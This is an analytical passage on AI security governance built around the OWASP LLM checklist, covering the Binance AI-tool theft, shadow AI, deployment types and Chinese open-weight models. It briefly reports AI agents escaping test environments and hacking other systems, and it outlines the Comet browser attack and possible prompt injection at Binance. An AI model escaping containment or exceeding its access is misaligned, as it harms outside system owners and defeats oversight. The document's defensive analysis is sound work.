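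### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers had spent five months getting into employees' computers. On October 20 they used one of those computers and an internal Binance AI tool to take over two developers' systems, and the theft followed nine days later.

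Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack was new in its use of the victim's AI, since no other step needed a model. The case is hard to place in a grid that sorts threats by whether AI was the weapon or the target, because the attackers used Binance's own AI as a weapon. Ownership is the more useful test for a CISO, and the case belongs in this section because Binance could restrict its own AI but not a criminal's.

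Binance's response supports this. *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that co-chief executive He Yi said the theft may be linked to overly broad access rights that Binance granted while introducing its internal AI tools. The company has not established the final technical cause. *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Binance will now limit employees to the information their jobs require, which is the checklist's principle of least privilege.

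It is less clear whether the control-plane problem played any part. It did if the attackers fooled the tool with text. But if they used an employee's access and the tool worked as designed, a model immune to prompt injection would have made no difference, and only narrower permissions would have helped. Even those might not have prevented the theft, since the attackers also exploited several weaknesses unrelated to AI.

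### Agents that left their test environments

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported that December. No outside adversary was attacking the two companies' agents, so the cases belong in this category only because it includes applications that fail as well as those under attack.

The owners of the other systems would see an agent that breaks in as an intruder, whatever its developer intended, and they need the same defenses as against criminals who use AI. The same event therefore falls into different categories depending on which organization's CISO is classifying it. The checklist's threat-modeling questions cover harm to the organization, its staff and its customers, but not to anyone else. Its legal section comes closer to covering outsiders, with an item on liability for injury and property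 damage that AI systems cause.

OWASP released a separate Top 10 for agents in December 2025, and it includes rogue agents, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Dunn was already uneasy about agents in her 2025 conversation with ITSPmagazine. LLMs failed her so often that she wanted a person involved in their work. Having a person approve every step would remove much of the reason to use an agent, but a company could require approval before an agent crosses a trust boundary, such as the edge of a test environment. The company would have to enforce this outside the model, for example by blocking network connections until a person allows them, because an agent may not follow a rule that exists only in its prompt.

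## Unapproved AI use by employees and the five ways to deploy a model

Shadow AI can expose company data without an attacker, as when an employee who wants to finish a report sooner puts the data into a tool that nobody has reviewed. OWASP's checklist describes three routes: unapproved online tools, unsafe browser plugins, and approved software that gains LLM features through an update. A company's options for dealing with them depend partly on what it offers employees instead, and the checklist's deployment types describe what it could offer.

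### Three routes into the company

An employee using an online tool chooses the tool and the text to paste into it. A browser plugin takes less effort to use and can leak more data. For example, a plugin that summarizes web pages has to read them, so when an employee opens a customer's record in the browser, the plugin may send the record to its maker.

The third route is a hard case because no employee chose it. A company might have approved a video-meeting program in 2022. If an update then adds a button that transcribes and summarizes meetings, an employee who clicks it is using approved software in the normal way. Dunn told ITSPmagazine that any company using Workday, a human resources system, already has AI in its environment. She linked this to New York's audit requirement for such algorithms, so an update can bring new legal duties as well as leaks.

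AI that nobody reviewed is handling company data, so the category still makes sense for a CISO, even though "shadow" is an odd word for a feature that the supplier advertises. Telling employees to avoid unapproved tools doesn't help here. The company has to get suppliers to announce new AI features and keep them switched off until someone has reviewed them. The supplier may have held the data for years, so the reviewer should ask what has changed, such as whether the supplier now trains a model on the data or passes it to another company.

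Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the consultancy KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of the employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, and more than half said they hid their use of AI. The first figure is only a rough measure of shadow AI, because it can include people who misuse an approved tool and leaves out people whose employers have no AI policy to break. It probably also misses most use through the third route, since employees may not know that an update added AI.

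### Dunn's argument against blocking

Dunn argued against blocking LLMs because filters miss too many tools and because a team without AI would face attackers who have it. She mentioned Poe, a site that offers many chatbots, where an employee who can't open ChatGPT's own page may find a similar model.

The first argument is right that some employees will get around a block, but the block can still reduce leaks. Suppose 400 employees paste confidential text into public chatbots each month. The company blocks the popular ones, 300 employees give up, and 100 find a way around. The block has stopped three quarters of the leaks, but the remaining 100 employees now use personal phones or obscure sites, where the security team can't see them. If the company also offers an approved chatbot, many of the 100 will probably switch, because getting around a block is a nuisance. Dunn's objection is therefore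 much stronger against a company that only blocks chatbots than against one that also provides an alternative.

Dunn's second argument, that attackers use AI, is a good reason to give AI to the people who defend the network but a weak reason to give it to the accounts department, which has to make its own business case.

### Where the checklist accepts a ban

The checklist tells organizations to restrict or prohibit generative AI where they have concerns about enforceable rights or intellectual property. It warns that copyright requires human authorship, and that code from a chatbot could put a company's ownership of its product in doubt. A games studio that lets a chatbot design its main character may be unable to stop a rival from copying the character.

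An approved tool doesn't solve this problem, because a good contract with the supplier can keep the studio's drawings confidential but can't make a person the author of a picture that a model generated. A written ban is useful here even if employees could get around a filter, because the studio can put the same rule in its contractor agreements and ask contractors to confirm how they made each piece.

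Dunn ran into a small version of this problem when she asked ChatGPT for jokes in the style of the comedian Jim Gaffigan for a presentation. The jokes were funny, but she wasn't comfortable using them because it felt like plagiarism. No filter would have caught the problem, since she had permission to use the tool and gave it nothing confidential.

### The threat of not using LLMs

Against these reasons for restriction, the checklist sets the costs of going without LLMs:

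- a competitive disadvantage
- looking outdated to customers and partners
- being unable to personalize communications at scale
- stagnating innovation
- inefficient operations
- more human error
- poor use of staff

Dunn's figure sorts AI threats into five categories: threats from not using AI models, threats using AI models, threats to AI models, threats from AI models, and legal and regulatory threats. OWASP's *TENZING*, the documentation for a tool that produces OWASP's PDFs, reproduces these labels in English. Shadow AI has no category of its own. An employee's leak could go under threats from AI models, or under legal and regulatory threats if it breaks a privacy law.

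The checklist gives no figures for the disadvantages of not using LLMs, and some of the disadvantages overlap. Human error belongs on the list only for tasks where a model makes fewer mistakes than a person. Dunn was more cautious when she told ITSPmagazine that an LLM may be the wrong algorithm for the problem, and that a company's current method may be the most cost-effective. A company that decides against an LLM after looking into this has not overlooked a threat, so the checklist's warning is more useful to one that bans LLMs without checking what it gives up.

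### What the checklist asks for

For employees' use of AI, the checklist starts with an inventory of AI services and tools, their owners, and the data sources and their sensitivity. The acceptable-use matrix, its table of permitted tools, works best if it also covers which data each tool may handle. For example, a company might allow published marketing text in a public chatbot, allow internal documents only in its licensed assistant, and ban AI plugins until the security team has tested them.

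Under the data rules, employees should not put protected or confidential data into tools the business does not manage. The checklist also includes technical enforcement of data policies, so Dunn's doubts about blocking do not apply to every technical control. For instance, a company could let employees open a public chatbot but stop them from uploading files marked confidential.

Training should reach all employees, with extra material for groups such as developers, lawyers and human resources staff. The checklist also calls for open communication about how the organization uses AI. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist* explains that open communication matters for shadow AI because employees who fear punishment will keep using the tools without mentioning it. The Melbourne survey's finding on hidden use fits this explanation, though people may also hide their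 AI use to get credit for the work.

One way to start would be to give employees a month to report the tools they use, with a promise that nobody will get into trouble. The security team could then approve the safe ones and find replacements for the rest. It would have to act quickly, because an employee who expects to lose a useful tool for six months has little reason to report it.

### Six steps before choosing a model

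The checklist puts its strategy into a figure with six steps. The Japanese edition, OWASP's *LLM AI サイバーセキュリティとガバナンスのチェックリスト* (2024), gives them as text:

1. Build resilience by using threat modeling to find immediate threats, checking security controls, and looking for rogue apps that imitate well-known brands.
2. Update contracts, confidentiality agreements, and governance and security policies to cover LLMs.
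3. Update training for employees, developers and legal staff.
4. Bring in business leaders and agree on a strategy with them.
5. Update the vetting of suppliers to include the AI features in their products.
6. Choose a deployment strategy.

These steps are some of the order that Chris Hughes expected organizations to struggle with. Choosing a model comes last, so a company deals with the AI it already has before it buys more. The steps don't mention the business case that Dunn puts first, and business leaders don't get involved until step four. That is reasonable because the first three steps are mostly worth taking whatever the company decides about LLMs.

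The rogue apps in step one don't fit neatly into a classification that treats shadow AI as a threat without an adversary, because an employee who installs a fake ChatGPT app means no harm but the person who made it does. Training and an approved alternative would help with both ordinary shadow AI and fake apps, but only fake apps call for an incident response.

### The five deployment types

The checklist recommends choosing a deployment type by weighing the sensitivity of the use, the capabilities needed and the resources available, to balance convenience against control. Dunn told Infosecurity Magazine that the five types are a practical framework to start from.

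The text refers to five deployment types, but the figure in OWASP's Japanese edition shows six because it separates chatbots from API access. It recommends the same precautions for both, a company policy and employee training, so they can reasonably count as one type. The figure gives a benefit and ways to reduce risk for each type, and names products for all but the last. The assessments below go further than the figure and describe typical arrangements.

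| Type and examples | Who holds the data | Who can change the model | Effect on threats | Skill and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access (ChatGPT, Perplexity) | The provider, usually on standard terms | The provider | Employees can easily leak data, but the organization has no model server to protect | Little of either |
| Licensed (Microsoft Copilot, Salesforce Einstein GPT) | The supplier, under a business contract | The supplier, while the customer controls settings and access | Less shadow AI, but more harm if employees have access to too many files | License fees and careful management of permissions |
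| Pre-trained (Qwen 1.5, DBRX) | The organization, if it runs the model itself | The organization | No leaks to a model provider, but the organization must secure the server and check what it downloads | Specialist engineers and powerful hardware |
| Fine-tuned (Med-PaLM, Llama 2) | The organization or its cloud supplier | The organization, as far as the license or service allows | Possibly fewer errors in a specialty, but private training data may turn up in answers | The same, plus good training examples |
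| Custom | The organization | The organization | Less dependence on suppliers, but the organization is responsible for every flaw in training | Far more of both |

The figure doesn't clearly separate the pre-trained and fine-tuned types. Both involve fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. They differ in whether the organization starts with a general model or a specialized one, but Llama 2, a general model, appears among the specialized ones. The checklist calls fine-tuning expensive but essential for better performance, yet describes retrieval-augmented generation as the more efficient method. Retrieval works with both licensed and custom models, so an organization that mainly wants answers from its own documents may not need the types further down the table.

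Hosting its own model also gives a company new ways to lose data. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) identified 320,102 publicly accessible LLM services and found widespread security flaws in open-source deployments, including unauthorized access and leaks of system information. Some of these services may be run by hobbyists or public on purpose, so the total is not a count of corporate failures. But a company that leaves its model server open to the internet could expose the same records it was trying to keep from a chatbot provider.

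Amazon Web Services had published a similar scheme, the Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix, in October 2023. Its five scopes are consumer apps, enterprise apps, pre-trained models, fine-tuned models and self-trained models. The two schemes differ mainly in where they put applications built on a model's API. AWS puts them with pre-trained models, because the customer is building an application, while the checklist's figure puts API access next to public chatbots. AWS's placement seems better for security, since whoever builds the application has to secure it. The checklist's figure credits only Dunn. The checklist also introduces its types with the word "scopes", but the word is too common to show that she borrowed from AWS.

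### A health insurer's claims

Suppose a health insurer wants a model to summarize long claims files for the employees who review them.

With **public access**, a reviewer pastes a claim into a free chatbot, which sends the patient's diagnosis to a company that has no suitable contract with the insurer. The insurer should forbid pasting in real claims, but it could safely test the chatbot's summaries with invented ones. If the summaries are poor, the insurer avoids paying for any of the other four types.

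With a **licensed model**, the insurer can negotiate how long the supplier keeps the claims and whether it may train on them. The main worry is then file permissions. If the insurer has carelessly given reviewers access to too many files, and the assistant can search all of them, a reviewer could ask it to summarize a colleague's medical history. The reviewer could already open that file, but finding it would have taken longer without the assistant.

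With a **pre-trained model** on its own servers, the insurer can keep the claims in-house, but it needs people to run the servers, install patches and test each new version of the model. A **fine-tuned medical model** may handle doctors' abbreviations better. But if the insurer trains it on real claims, one patient's details may appear in another patient's summary, so the insurer should remove names and other identifying details first.

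A **custom model** would be hard to justify. The insurer would have to spend heavily to teach it ordinary English before it could summarize anything, and its summaries would probably still be worse than a licensed model's.

The licensed model looks best for most insurers, provided they fix the permissions first. Insurers still need to check the output of all five types. If the insurer summarizes 2,000 claims a day and 1% of the summaries leave out something important, reviewers receive 20 misleading summaries a day. A reviewer should therefore read the full file before refusing a claim.

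### What the system is allowed to do

The deployment types sort systems by how much control an organization has over the model, which is a poor guide to how much damage a system can do. The insurer's custom model, which has no tools, can write a bad summary or reveal something from its training data. A consumer AI agent with access to an employee's mailbox can also read years of correspondence and send messages in the employee's name. The agent may well be more dangerous than the insurer's model, even though it belongs to the most convenient type and takes a few minutes to set up, while the insurer's model took two years to build.

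Indusface's *OWASP Top 10 LLM* cites Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which let attackers steal emails and banking credentials through ordinary web pages. Indusface, which sells security services, also notes that excessive agency rose from sixth in OWASP's 2025 list to third in 2026, the biggest move of any risk. In 2024 an unapproved chatbot mostly received what employees pasted into it, so the checklist's order of types was a better guide to risk then than it is now.

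Agents also change the argument about blocking, because a company that can't list every AI tool can still refuse to let outside applications connect to its mailboxes. An AI browser is harder to block because it acts through the employee's login and its activity may look just like the employee's, so the company has to control which browsers run on its computers.

An organization needs to ask who runs each model, what each system can read and do, and which actions need a person's approval. OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* partly addresses these questions by calling for an impact analysis of each AI initiative, including whether the law prohibits that type of application. In November 2026, OWASP published the second version of a separate guide to securing agentic applications.

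### Cheap models from China

Downloadable models have made control less expensive, which weakens the trade-off between convenience and control. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

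The checklist's figure lists Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as an example of the pre-trained type. The figure does not include the model's origin. By the checklist's measure, a company that runs Qwen on its own servers has a lot of control, since it can alter the model and keep its data in-house. Using Qwen through Alibaba's service would send the data to Alibaba. A general warning about Chinese models can obscure this difference.

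Even when a company runs a model itself, it did not choose the training data and can't read the weights the way an engineer reads code, so tests might miss a tendency to write insecure software in rare situations. This applies to downloaded American models too, but a buyer who distrusts the developer has more reason to worry.

The chairs also warn that removing the models later would take years. That seems likely for a company that has fine-tuned a model and built many products around it, but less likely for a company that can switch models by changing a setting and repeating its tests. A company that wants federal contracts should find out how long switching would take before it commits to a model.

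Cursor shows how this problem can reach a company that never downloaded a model. A customer may approve an American coding tool without knowing that it runs partly on a Chinese model, and the supplier can change the model in an update. The checklist already includes tracking model cards, the documents that describe a model, even for models used through a third party. To answer a customer or regulator who asks about Chinese models, a company needs an inventory that lists each product and the model inside it.
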